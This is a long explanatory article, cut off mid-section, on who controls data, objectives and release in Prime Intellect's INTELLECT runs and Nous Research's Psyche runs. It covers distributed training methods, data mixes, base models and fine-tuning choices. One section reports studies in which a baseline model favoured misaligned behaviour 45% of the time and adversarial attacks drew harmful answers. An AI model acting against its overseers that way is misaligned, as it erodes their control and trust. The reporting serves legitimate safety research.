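# Who controls data, objectives and release in Prime Intellect and Psyche training runs

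## How these runs are organised and which decisions shape a model

The companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research train large language models, the software behind chatbots, and have done part of this training on graphics processors (GPUs) that belong to other people. Most developers put thousands of GPUs in one building and join them with very fast cables. In these two companies' best-known runs, distant machines trained a single model together over the internet. The coordinating organisation is the company that plans a training run and publishes the model. A compute contributor is a person or firm that supplies GPUs to the run, whether as a gift, for money or for a reward in tokens.

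Both companies connect this arrangement with control over AI. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, on Prime Intellect's first large run of this kind, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) argue that the concentration of computing power in a few firms and states creates "significant points of control". Nous Research goes further in *Democratizing AI*, its introduction to the Psyche network on which it trains, and promises models "that aren't controlled by any single entity". Whether pooled GPUs can achieve that depends on who makes the choices that shape a model, which occur at different stages of training.

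### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, software feeds the model a huge quantity of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. These directions of change are called gradients. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the cycle repeats. INTELLECT-1 trained on 1 trillion tokens. The data mix is the list of datasets and the share of tokens drawn from each.

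Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Everything done afterwards is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations containing the kind of answers its developers want. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates several answers to a task and a program scores them. Each answer is called a rollout, and a set of tasks with its scoring code is called an RL environment.

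*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the report on the third model in Prime Intellect's series, describes a training method that subtracts the average score for a task from the score of each rollout, or attempt, at that task. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, and the scoring program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, and training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every adjusted score is zero and the task has no effect on training.

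Hyperparameters are the settings that people fix, as opposed to the weights, which training adjusts. The learning rate, for instance, sets how far each step moves the weights. Some hyperparameters look technical and still carry a judgement about what a good answer is. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, wanted a model that keeps to a requested length of reasoning, so they defined the reward as

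total reward = task reward − α × |requested length − actual length|

and set α to 0.0003. A correct solution earned 1. One that ran 1,000 tokens over or under the requested length therefore lost 0.3 of it, and a larger α would have put obedience on length further ahead of correctness.

### How distant machines train one model

In conventional distributed pretraining, GPUs exchange gradients after every step, which is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculated that training a model of 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years if the machines had typical home upload speeds and exchanged all their gradients at each step. The connections in INTELLECT-1 were much faster, but still had roughly a thousandth of the capacity of those inside a data centre.

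Prime Intellect's answer for pretraining was DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Every node, meaning one server with its GPUs, begins with an identical copy of the weights and trains alone on its own portion of the data. In INTELLECT-1 it did so for 100 local steps, which took about 38 minutes. By then the copies have drifted apart. Each node subtracts its present weights from the weights it started with, the nodes average these differences, and a second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the old weights. With k nodes:

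Δ = (1/k) × Σ (old weights − weights of node i)

new weights = OuterOpt(old weights, Δ)

If a weight starts at 0.50 and three nodes move it to 0.46, 0.48 and 0.47, the differences are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, which average 0.03. The shared weight then moves to about 0.47, with the exact value depending on the outer optimizer, and all three nodes continue from there. Every node counts equally in the average, and its contribution depends on the data and settings it ran with.

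INTELLECT-1 also rounded the differences before sending them, so that they took up a quarter of the space. Together with the 100 local steps, this cut communication 400-fold. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the exchange took a median of 103 seconds with all nodes in the United States, where the GPUs spent about 96% of the time computing, and 469 seconds across three continents, where they spent about 83%. The method lowers model quality, and the loss grows with the number of nodes. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute.

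Nous Research chose to keep the exchange at every step and make the messages smaller. Its DisTrO family of optimizers uses the same mathematical transform as the JPEG image format. Each node keeps a running average of its past gradients (the momentum) and applies the transform to it, which splits the average into components of very unequal size. The node sends only the largest components, as a list of values and positions, and the other nodes reconstruct an approximate update from them. On Psyche, Nous Research made the messages more than three times smaller by sending only the sign of each component, plus or minus, instead of its value. The GPUs start the next step without waiting for the messages to arrive, and an update computed in step 1 enters the weights in step 3.

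Reinforcement learning is easier to split up, because generating rollouts and changing weights are separate jobs. In INTELLECT-2, compute contributors' machines downloaded the current weights, generated answers to mathematics and coding tasks, and uploaded them. Trusted machines called validators checked the uploads. A trusted training cluster then computed every change to the weights and sent out the new version. Sending it took 14 minutes on average, so contributors worked with weights at least two steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues had already tested such delays on a model of 1.5 billion parameters and found that delays of up to four steps did not change its reward curve.

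Anyone with a machine that met the technical requirements could contribute to INTELLECT-2 without needing permission. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes, and the rollout machines did over four times as much computation as the trusted cluster. Most of the computation therefore happened outside Prime Intellect, but all the weight updates happened inside it.

### Doing the work and deciding what the work is

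The values of a model, in the sense used here, are its stable tendencies in what it refuses, which views it favours and whose interests it serves. The term implies nothing about an inner life. A chatbot that declines most medical questions has values in this sense, and so does one that always takes its user's side. People shape these tendencies, on purpose or by accident, when they decide:

- which text the model pretrains on, and in what proportions
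- which base model to start from, if they skip pretraining and build on another developer's work
- which example conversations and preference pairs go into fine-tuning
- which RL environments to use, including the code that settles what counts as a good answer
- the hyperparameters
- when to start the run, change it or stop it, and which saved copy of the weights to keep
- what to publish, and under which licence

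Of these decisions, those about data and scoring code directly affect what a model will and won't do, while the learning rate mostly affects how well the training works. The decision to publish doesn't change the published weights but determines who may alter them later. The choice of tasks may also change behaviour that none of the tasks was about. INTELLECT-2 was trained only on mathematics and coding, and it scored 81.5 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 83.4 for the model it started from. Jaghouar and colleagues think the narrow choice of tasks probably caused the drop. The drop is small and comes from one comparison, so this is weak evidence.

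Running a GPU is not one of the decisions that shape a model. The word "decentralised" can mean that machines with many owners do the computation, or that many people decide what to compute, and people often use it without distinguishing the two. Either can exist alone. A thousand people could vote on a recipe that one company then runs in its own building, and hundreds of machines on several continents can run a recipe that a handful of employees wrote. Nous Research, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, describes its runs as coordinated on the Solana blockchain "with no human intermediary". This fits the record-keeping, which a program on that blockchain (the coordinator contract) handles. In the same post, however, the company sets out which datasets it is mixing and how it will use trial runs to choose hyperparameters.

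*Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that Nous Research later trained Hermes 4.3 twice from the same base model, once in the traditional centralised way and once over Psyche, and that the Psyche version did better on a set of downstream tasks. Nous changed the optimizer along with the hardware, and its post gives no side-by-side figures on refusals, so the comparison can't show that the two versions have identical values. It does show that a coordinating organisation can move a planned training job from its own GPUs to a distributed network without giving up control of the plan.

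### The runs and whose GPUs they used

| Run | Date | Size | Kind of training | Source of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | October–November 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Pretraining, then post-training | For pretraining, 30 compute contributors; up to 14 nodes (112 GPUs) at once |
| 15B run (Nous) | December 2024 | 15 billion parameters | Pretraining with DisTrO, before Psyche opened | Partner companies |
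| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | Released May 2025 | 32 billion parameters | RL on an existing model, QwQ-32B | Permissionless contributors for rollouts; a trusted cluster for weight updates |
| Consilience (Nous) | Announced May 2025 | 40 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens planned | Pretraining on Psyche | Psyche test network; Nous names no suppliers |
| Trial runs after Consilience (Nous) | 2025 | Several models, sizes not given | Pretraining experiments on Psyche | Psyche; Nous names no suppliers |
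| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | Released November 2025 | 106 billion parameters | Fine-tuning and RL on GLM-4.5-Air | One cluster of 512 GPUs; no compute contributors |
| Hermes 4.3 (Nous) | December 2025 | 36 billion parameters | Post-training of Seed-OSS-36B on Psyche | 24 nodes in data centres; Nous names no suppliers |
| INTELLECT-3.1 (Prime Intellect) | After INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion parameters | Further RL on INTELLECT-3 | Model card names no source |

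Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, dates the INTELLECT-2 release post to 11 May 2025 and the INTELLECT-3 post to 26 November 2025. Nous Research's project list dates the launch of Psyche to 14 May 2025, and Mammoth Times (2025) reported on Hermes 4.3 in early December. Psyche began as a permissioned network, so machines needed approval to join, unlike INTELLECT-2's rollout machines.

The first two INTELLECT models depended on outside GPUs, but Senghaas and colleagues carried out both of INTELLECT-3's training stages, and the experiments that led up to them, over two months on one cluster of 64 interconnected servers. Prime Intellect's release post, *INTELLECT-3*, gives the same account, and Epoch AI also classes the run as centralised. Neither of Prime Intellect's documents makes clear whether the company owns or rents the cluster, but renting out a whole cluster would not make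 its owner a participant in a pooled run. INTELLECT-3 therefore had no GPU contributors who could have a say over the model. This makes it a useful comparison, because it shows how the same company makes decisions when it does not rely on contributed GPUs.

Outside GPUs still contributed indirectly to INTELLECT-3. Its coding tasks make heavy use of SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset that Prime Intellect had produced in an earlier, separate project with a decentralised network of machines.

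Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025) describes the model as INTELLECT-3 with additional reinforcement learning. The company had said in the INTELLECT-3 post that it was continuing the training, so INTELLECT-3.1 was probably trained on the same kind of cluster, but this is a guess.

There is little sign of new pooled runs from either company in 2026. The release list on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page in July 2026 mentions Psyche only in the description of Hermes 4.3, and not for two newer models, one for programming and one for mathematics. Experiments may have run on the network without leading to a release. Prime Intellect's posts from May and June 2026 cover hosted evaluations, synthetic tasks and a partnership around Nvidia's Nemotron models. *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a cloud business that helps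 customers adapt open models.

All these runs are much smaller than the largest ones. Epoch AI estimated that the biggest pretraining runs over the internet, including INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about a thousandth of its estimate for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 also lags in quality. It has 10 billion parameters but would score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same period.

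The range also suggests that Consilience stopped well short of its plan. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For INTELLECT-1 this gives 6×10²², which matches Epoch's figure. For Consilience's 40 billion parameters and planned 20 trillion tokens, it gives 4.8×10²⁴, eight times the top of the range.

In December 2025, Epoch reported that the compute in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates the two would meet in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the rates will hold. It considers the technical obstacles manageable and the supply of GPUs the real limit. Based on the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, it estimates that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

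## Choosing the pretraining data

INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 started from models that other developers had pretrained, so those developers had already chosen the pretraining data. For INTELLECT-1, Consilience and the trial runs that followed Consilience, the coordinating organisation chose the data.

### The INTELLECT-1 mix

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on five public datasets that other groups had already cleaned, and collected no new text itself. Two come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets: FineWeb, a large collection of English web pages, and FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that an automatic filter rated as educational. DCLM-baseline is another filtered collection of web pages, from a consortium of university and industry researchers. OpenWebMath contains web pages with mathematics, and The Stack contains source code from GitHub. The four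 web datasets all draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

Jaghouar and colleagues give two sets of percentages because the mix changed late in the run. The token counts below are calculated from those percentages, assuming the change came after exactly 800 billion of the 1 trillion tokens.

| Dataset | Share before the change | Share after it | Tokens before (billion) | Tokens after (billion) | Total (billion) |
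|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 55% | 80% | 440 | 160 | 600 |
| FineWeb | 10% | 10% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The Stack V1 (popular languages) | 20% | 10% | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| DCLM-baseline | 10% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| OpenWebMath | 5% | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The 800 billion is approximate. Jaghouar and colleagues place the change "around 80%" of the way through, at step 74,700. Each node trained on its own data, so a step covered more tokens when more nodes took part, and the run grew from 4 nodes to as many as 14. The final phase may therefore have used more than a fifth of the tokens. If it used 30%, FineWeb-Edu would have supplied 625 billion tokens in total and The Stack 170 billion, so the overall mix would be similar.

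The acknowledgements give the best clue to who composed the mix. Prime Intellect thanks Elie Bakouch for his help with "composing the dataset" in *INTELLECT–1*, the post that launched the run, and for "his work on the dataset" in *INTELLECT-1 Release*. Bakouch worked at Hugging Face, which made the two datasets that supplied most of the text, and he co-authored the technical report. "Help" suggests that Prime Intellect's own staff shared the decision, though the company doesn't say who set the percentages.

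Hugging Face also supplied GPUs. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), the model card for the base model, lists it as a compute contributor alongside Arcee AI, several other firms and a number of people known only by usernames. So one compute contributor had an employee involved in choosing the data, but he seems far more likely to have been involved because he knew the datasets than because his employer had lent machines. Prime Intellect thanks the contributors listed by username for computing power and nothing else.

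Contributors could not choose the text their machines trained on either. Prime Intellect shuffled the datasets beforehand, drawing at random from 12 streams at once, and published the shuffled files. It prepared over 6 trillion tokens this way, about six times what the run could use.

The company's release post lists The Stack v2 as the source of the code data, but its model card and technical report list The Stack V1. The technical report is probably right because it is the most specific, listing the subset of popular programming languages.

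### The change at step 74,700

Jaghouar and colleagues changed INTELLECT-1's data mix at the start of the annealing phase, the final stretch of training, when the learning rate fell after staying constant for most of the run. By then the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was much lower on code than on ordinary text, so they gave more weight to the data with higher loss.

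This explains why the share of code was halved. It may also explain the removal of OpenWebMath, which Jaghouar and colleagues mention in the same sentence. It doesn't explain why DCLM-baseline, which is ordinary web text, went from 10% to nothing while the less strictly filtered FineWeb kept its 10%.

Loss is also a doubtful guide to what a model still needs to learn. Code is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases, so a model can predict most of its tokens and still be a poor programmer. Web text contains many names, dates and odd phrases that stay unpredictable however long the model trains. Always training on the text with the highest loss would therefore favour the noisiest pages, whereas FineWeb-Edu is among the least noisy collections available.

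The launch post suggests a second motive. Prime Intellect was already planning a cool-down on "a high-quality dataset" to improve performance, so some kind of late switch was part of the design before any GPUs joined. The company then gave loss as its reason for the particular mix it switched to. Both considerations probably played a part.

Changing the data at this stage is common. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, did the same with a model of 8 billion parameters. Marin had trained the model on a mix based on DCLM and was running low on that data. So when it began lowering the learning rate, at 3.78 trillion tokens, it added text it considered better, following earlier open models such as Olmo 2.

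Prime Intellect reports no second run that kept the old mix, so it is impossible to tell whether the switch improved INTELLECT-1. The base model scored 8.1% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. MPT-7B, a smaller model trained on as many tokens, scored 8.3%, and LLaMA-13B scored 17.3%. Dropping the mathematics pages for the last 200 billion tokens is very unlikely to have helped on this test, but the models also differ in architecture, size and the rest of their data.

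The change also affected what contributors' GPUs were used for. In October they were training a model on a mix that was 20% code. By the end, the same machines were training it on a mix that was 10% code and almost all English web pages otherwise. Jaghouar and colleagues present this as their own adjustment and mention no consultation.

### What the filters let through

FineWeb-Edu makes up about 60% of INTELLECT-1's pretraining data, so the way Hugging Face built it matters more than any other feature of the mix. Its researchers wrote a prompt describing what makes a web page useful for teaching at school level, and had Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, use it to score nearly half a million pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to predict those scores, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. This left about 1.3 trillion of roughly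 15 trillion tokens.

Models trained on the pages that pass the filter do much better on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, than models trained on plain FineWeb, so the filter is an effective way to get good test results from a limited number of tokens. It also removes a lot of text that is neither spam nor full of errors. It keeps a clear explanation of photosynthesis but drops most forum quarrels and diary entries about divorce, however well written, because they aren't teaching material. A model trained on the filtered pages would probably know more of what textbooks cover and less about how people argue, complain and joke, although nobody seems to have measured this for INTELLECT-1.

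The filter behind DCLM-baseline has a different bias, which favours pages that read like patient answers to questions. The DCLM team trained a classifier to recognise text that resembles two sets of good examples. One was a selection of highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of questions and chatbot answers put together by Teknium, a co-founder of Nous Research. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 64% on MMLU. Like Hugging Face's researchers, the DCLM team offered such scores as evidence that its filter was good.

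Other people's judgements had therefore already shaped the text before Prime Intellect set its percentages. FineWeb-Edu reflected the judgements of Meta, whose model did the scoring, and Hugging Face, which worded the prompt. DCLM-baseline, a much smaller share of the mix, reflected those of people who voted on Reddit posts. The makers of both datasets publish their data and methods, so Prime Intellect or a contributor could have inspected these judgements, but only the company could respond by changing the mix.

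Language is a cruder filter. Prime Intellect describes the corpus as English text and code, so the model learned about other countries mostly from English-language pages, apart from stray passages in other languages that the cleaning missed. The fine-tuning data later added a comparatively tiny number of multilingual examples.

Most published books are also missing, as are newspapers behind paywalls and anything that people say but don't write down. Prime Intellect describes no filter of its own for hateful or dangerous material, so INTELLECT-1 relied on whatever cleaning the dataset makers had done.

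### Consilience and the idea of a "true" base model

Nous Research took nearly the opposite approach with Consilience. It planned to use 14 trillion tokens of FineWeb and 4 trillion of FineWeb-2, Hugging Face's companion collection in other languages, from which Nous had removed some less common languages. It added The Stack V2, about 0.2 trillion tokens of code, repeated until it counted as 1 trillion. These parts add up to 19 trillion tokens, of which FineWeb makes up 74%, FineWeb-2 21% and code 5%. Nous gave the total as 20 trillion, and rounding may explain the difference.

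Nous says it chose these datasets over specialised ones designed to raise benchmark scores because it wanted a "true" base model, representative of "the entirety of the creative output of humanity". For the same reason, it left out a final annealing stage like the one Prime Intellect used at step 74,700. Nous thinks annealing makes a base model easier to use and better at tests but may restrict its creativity. It planned to publish the raw version first and an annealed one afterwards.

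INTELLECT-1's pretraining mix had a much larger share of educational text than the mix planned for Consilience. If one FineWeb token in eleven passes the educational filter, Consilience's plan contained about 1.3 trillion such tokens, or 7% of the total, compared with at least 60% for INTELLECT-1. Nous's plan would have exposed a model to far more advertising, fan fiction and argument, so the model might imitate a wider range of people, including unpleasant ones.

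A web crawl leaves out much of human creativity. It includes only what people put online where a crawler could reach it, and FineWeb's cleaning removed a good part of that. Three quarters of the planned tokens are English text. Nous also removed some languages from FineWeb-2, which it mentions in half a sentence without listing them or explaining why. Removing languages can be sensible, since one with little text takes up room in training without the model ever learning it well. But for speakers of the removed languages, this was probably the most consequential decision about the data mix.

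Psyche's design gave GPU owners no say in choosing the pretraining data. Nous had already chosen the pages in the collection, and a random seed from the coordinator contract determines which pieces each machine trains on. The machine fetches those pieces from a server or reads them from its own copy.

### The trial runs that were to settle the next mix

Later in 2025, Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it was moving "from provability to performance" and would run a series of ablations to perfect a formula for future foundation models. In an ablation, researchers train several models that differ in one ingredient, measure them against a control model and keep the better recipe.

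The candidate datasets were FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb2-HQ (a filtered version of FineWeb-2), FinePDFs (text taken from PDF files), DCLM-baseline, Stack-Edu (code chosen for its educational value) and Nemotron-CC-Math (mathematics pages), "with more to come". Most of these were made by the kind of selection that Nous had avoided for Consilience because of its view of what a base model should be. Nous set that view aside within months, which makes sense for a developer whose first large model was a demonstration. Going by Nous's account, GPU owners who had joined Psyche because they liked the earlier approach had no part in the change.

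The Psyche Foundation, a non-profit that publishes models trained on Psyche, has six models of about 4 billion parameters each on its Hugging Face page, and their names give a rough idea of how the comparison worked. Each name starts with "dm", which presumably stands for data mix. Judging by the names, one model trained on FineWeb-Edu alone, one on DCLM alone, and one on both. The other three seem to add PDFs, code, or code plus mathematics to that pair. None of the names includes FineWeb2-HQ, so this round doesn't seem to have tested how much non-English web text to include.

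The winner of such a comparison depends heavily on the evaluation criteria, so someone who cares about programming will pick a different mix from the same six models than someone who cares about history. The number of training tokens is limited, so every token of code displaces a token of something else. Large ablation experiments with mixtures of web text, code and mathematics have found that adding pure code hurts performance mainly on tasks that need knowledge.

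Nous does not say who did the judging or what tests they used. The company's own researchers very probably did it. The Psyche Foundation's page lists four members, including Nous Research co-founders Teknium and Jeffrey Quesnelle, and a single account made all the latest model updates. There is no sign of a wider discussion. On Nous Research's public forum, the threads "Psyche's Next Training Run" and "Psyche - Future Directions" had no replies by the end of January 2026, and no thread title in the index mentions ablation results.

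Marin again shows that a developer can choose pretraining data more openly. In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, a public experiment log, the team first wrote that it wanted to know which of four data mixes gives the best result when the learning rate falls. It listed the mixes, from its original DCLM and code to a combination of Nvidia's Nemotron data, code and two further sources, and the criteria for comparing them, starting with the loss on Paloma, a test collection of varied text. Outsiders can object to these criteria before the result is in, but publishing them doesn't give outsiders a vote, and Paloma loss has little to do with values.

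Nous doesn't appear to have turned the ablations into a finished foundation model yet. Its newer releases build on other developers' models. For example, the programming model it had added to its release list by July 2026 is a post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen-3-14B.

### Evidence that pretraining text shapes values

The choice of pretraining data matters more if the text affects a model's values as well as its knowledge. Researchers can test this by training models that are identical except for the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly, mainly by adding synthetic documents. The ordinary model favoured misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the people in charge of an AI want, 45% of the time. Extra documents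 about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce a model's harmful answers by filtering unsafe web pages, rewriting some harmful ones with explanatory context, adding examples of refusals and tagging harmful passages. On standard safety tests, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. This drop reflects all four changes together, so it doesn't show what filtering alone would do.

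Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering out toxic data can also make a model harder to detoxify later. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on mixtures of a cleaned web corpus and posts from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse. Adding more 4chan data made the base model more toxic, but it also gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so techniques for suppressing toxic output worked better. After detoxification, the models trained on some 4chan data had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability.

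The evidence on political opinions is older. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining small existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then gave them a political questionnaire. The models' answers generally moved towards the leaning of the text, though mostly by small amounts.

The models in these experiments are close enough in size to INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, for some of the findings to carry over, but the changes to the training data are less comparable. Tice and colleagues added text directly about the behaviour they later measured, and Li and colleagues used one of the most abusive sources on the web. Prime Intellect raised the share of FineWeb-Edu from 55% to 80%, which shifted a very large number of tokens between kinds of text that differ in subject and tone. None of these experiments measured how such a shift affects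 a model's opinions or refusals.

In the study by Tice and colleagues, post-training weakened the effects of pretraining text, so the fine-tuning data probably has more influence than the pretraining data over what a model refuses. The pretraining data has more influence over which languages the model handles well and whose accounts of the world it was trained on, because a few billion tokens of fine-tuning can't make up for hundreds of billions missing from pretraining.

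Nous's trial models would allow a more direct test. They are the same size and seem to share a starting point, so apart from chance the main difference between them should be the data. Someone could download all six, give each the same list of contested statements and compare the probabilities they assign to agreeing and disagreeing. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the test would need several wordings, and the differences between models might be no larger than those between two runs on identical data. Running the test would take very little computing power, and it would measure the effect of the same kind of data choice that Prime Intellect and Nous made for their large runs.

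## Choosing the base model, fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning tasks

The starting models for INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 all came from Chinese companies. Models from other developers also wrote example answers, sorted tasks by difficulty or marked solutions during post-training.

| Model | Starting point | Other developers' models that helped | Who chose the data and tasks |
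|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect's own base model | Llama-3.1-405B (Meta), as a teacher | Arcee AI and Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to sort tasks | Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base (Z.ai) | DeepSeek-R1-0528, for example answers; CompassVerifier-7B, as a judge; two small Qwen3 models, to sort tasks | Prime Intellect |
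| Hermes 4.3 | Seed-OSS-36B-Base (ByteDance) | None named on the model card | Nous Research |

### Starting from another developer's model

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) from Alibaba's Qwen team. QwQ-32B is a finished chat model, so Alibaba's training had already shaped how it handles dangerous requests, political questions and rude users. None of the tasks Prime Intellect added dealt with these.

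Jaghouar and colleagues regarded QwQ-32B as the best reasoning model of its size. They found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had made from the same pretrained Alibaba model, was less likely to collapse during reinforcement learning. They suspect that Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning had made QwQ-32B fragile. But QwQ-32B started out much stronger, scoring 66.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench against the DeepSeek model's 55.1, and Prime Intellect apparently accepted the instability for that reason.

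INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 78.8 and QwQ-32B scored 76.6. It gained 1.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and half a point on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If two weeks of reinforcement learning changed its mathematics and programming this little, its refusals and opinions probably still come mostly from Alibaba's training, though the INTELLECT-2 report includes no test of either.

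For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a raw base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai also offers GLM-4.5-Air, which is the same base model with its own post-training. Prime Intellect therefore left out Z.ai's decisions about how a chatbot should behave and had to supply its own. On the model card, Senghaas and colleagues compare INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air. INTELLECT-3 scores higher on every benchmark, from 98.1 against 97.8 on a set of mathematics problems to 81.9 against 73.9 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All the benchmarks concern mathematics, programming, science or general knowledge. Comparing the two models would also suit a study of values, because both learned from the same pretraining text, and any consistent difference in what they refuse would come from post-training.

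Nous Research chose ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B as the base for a new version of Hermes, its series of chat models. Its stated reasons were that the model is small enough for a good home computer, is skilled with tools and reasoning, and can take in very long texts. It did not list values among those reasons. Nous Research planned to train "Hermes 4" on this base over Psyche, and released the result as Hermes 4.3.

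ByteDance published two versions of the base model, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data (artificial questions and answers) and one without. The model card for Hermes 4.3 lists the version with synthetic data, so Nous probably inherited some of the answering habits that ByteDance had introduced through its pretraining data.

A fine-tuned model also inherits knowledge from its base model. Hermes 4.3 scores 6.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the older Hermes 4 70B, which Nous built on a larger model from Meta, scores 17.9. The two are close on most other benchmarks. Fine-tuning taught both models to reason and follow instructions, but it could not give the smaller one facts it had not retained from pretraining.

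### Arcee AI's work on INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect worked with Arcee AI, a company that specialises in adapting smaller language models, to turn INTELLECT-1 into a chat model. Three Arcee employees co-authored the technical report, and the work relied on three Arcee tools: EvolKit to generate training examples, DistillKit to train the model to imitate a larger one, and MergeKit to combine finished models.

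In the INTELLECT-1 report, Jaghouar and colleagues describe 16 fine-tuning runs of between 1 and 3.3 billion tokens each, the most successful of which used 2.4 billion tokens over three passes. Next came eight preference-tuning runs with different combinations of datasets, and then 16 merges. A merge calculates a new model from the weights of several trained ones, in the simplest case by averaging them, so it combines their behaviors without further training.

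At each stage, someone had to choose the best candidate. Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain what made one fine-tuning run the most successful. They describe the preference runs as meant to raise particular benchmark scores and "align the model with human preferences", but they do not name the preference datasets or the people whose preferences were used. This is a large gap, since the report gives percentages for its pretraining data.

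The fine-tuning data are better documented. Arcee released three new datasets with the model: 75,000 examples from EvolKit, a collection called The-Tomb, and outputs of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The rest came from other developers and included general instruction sets, a Microsoft dataset of step-by-step answers, and examples of programming, mathematics, multilingual chat and software tool use. Four mathematics and code sets came from Tülu 3, a fully open post-training project by the non-profit research institute Ai2. Ai2's full Tülu 3 mix also contains examples that teach a model when to refuse, but these are not on the INTELLECT-1 list. Judging by the names and labels, none of the listed datasets was mainly meant to teach refusals or the handling of contested subjects. The general sets may still contain some examples of both, so the model's behaviour on such questions was largely a by-product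 of other people's chat data.

Llama's outputs deserve a closer look, because they passed on more than example answers. A logit is the score that a model gives to one possible next token, and the scores for all tokens together determine how likely each is. An ordinary training example teaches the model only the token that actually came next. Training on a larger model's logits, which developers call distillation, teaches it the larger model's probabilities for every token. The usual measure of the mismatch between the two models is

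loss = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose that after a question about picking locks, the teacher gives 55% to a token that begins a refusal, 35% to one that begins an explanation and 10% to everything else. If the student has 20%, 70% and 10%, the loss is about 0.31. It reaches zero only when the student is exactly as inclined to refuse as the teacher.

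Distillation of this kind works best if both models use the same list of tokens. INTELLECT-1 used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from the start of pretraining, and Jaghouar and colleagues call this a key advantage. Results improved further when they copied Llama's format for marking the turns of a conversation. The loss began at about 1.1 with this format and about 15 with another common one. They do not say what share of the fine-tuning tokens came with Llama's logits, so it is hard to tell how much Meta's judgement influenced the model.

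Post-training changed INTELLECT-1's scores far more than the late switch in pretraining data could have. It raised the model's GSM8K score from 8.1 to 38.6, its MMLU score from 37.5 to 49.9, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, from 35.5 to 42.2. Post-training used a few billion tokens, compared with a trillion in pretraining.

Arcee lent GPUs for the pretraining and also decided a good deal about how the finished model would talk. Its part in post-training depended on its tools and staff. There is no sign that any of the people who lent machines under usernames helped choose among the candidates.

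### Fine-tuning INTELLECT-3 on DeepSeek's answers

INTELLECT-3 had about 90 times as much fine-tuning data as INTELLECT-1's best run. Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned it in two stages. Their token counts for the general first stage add up to 217 billion, and the shares in this table are calculated from those counts.

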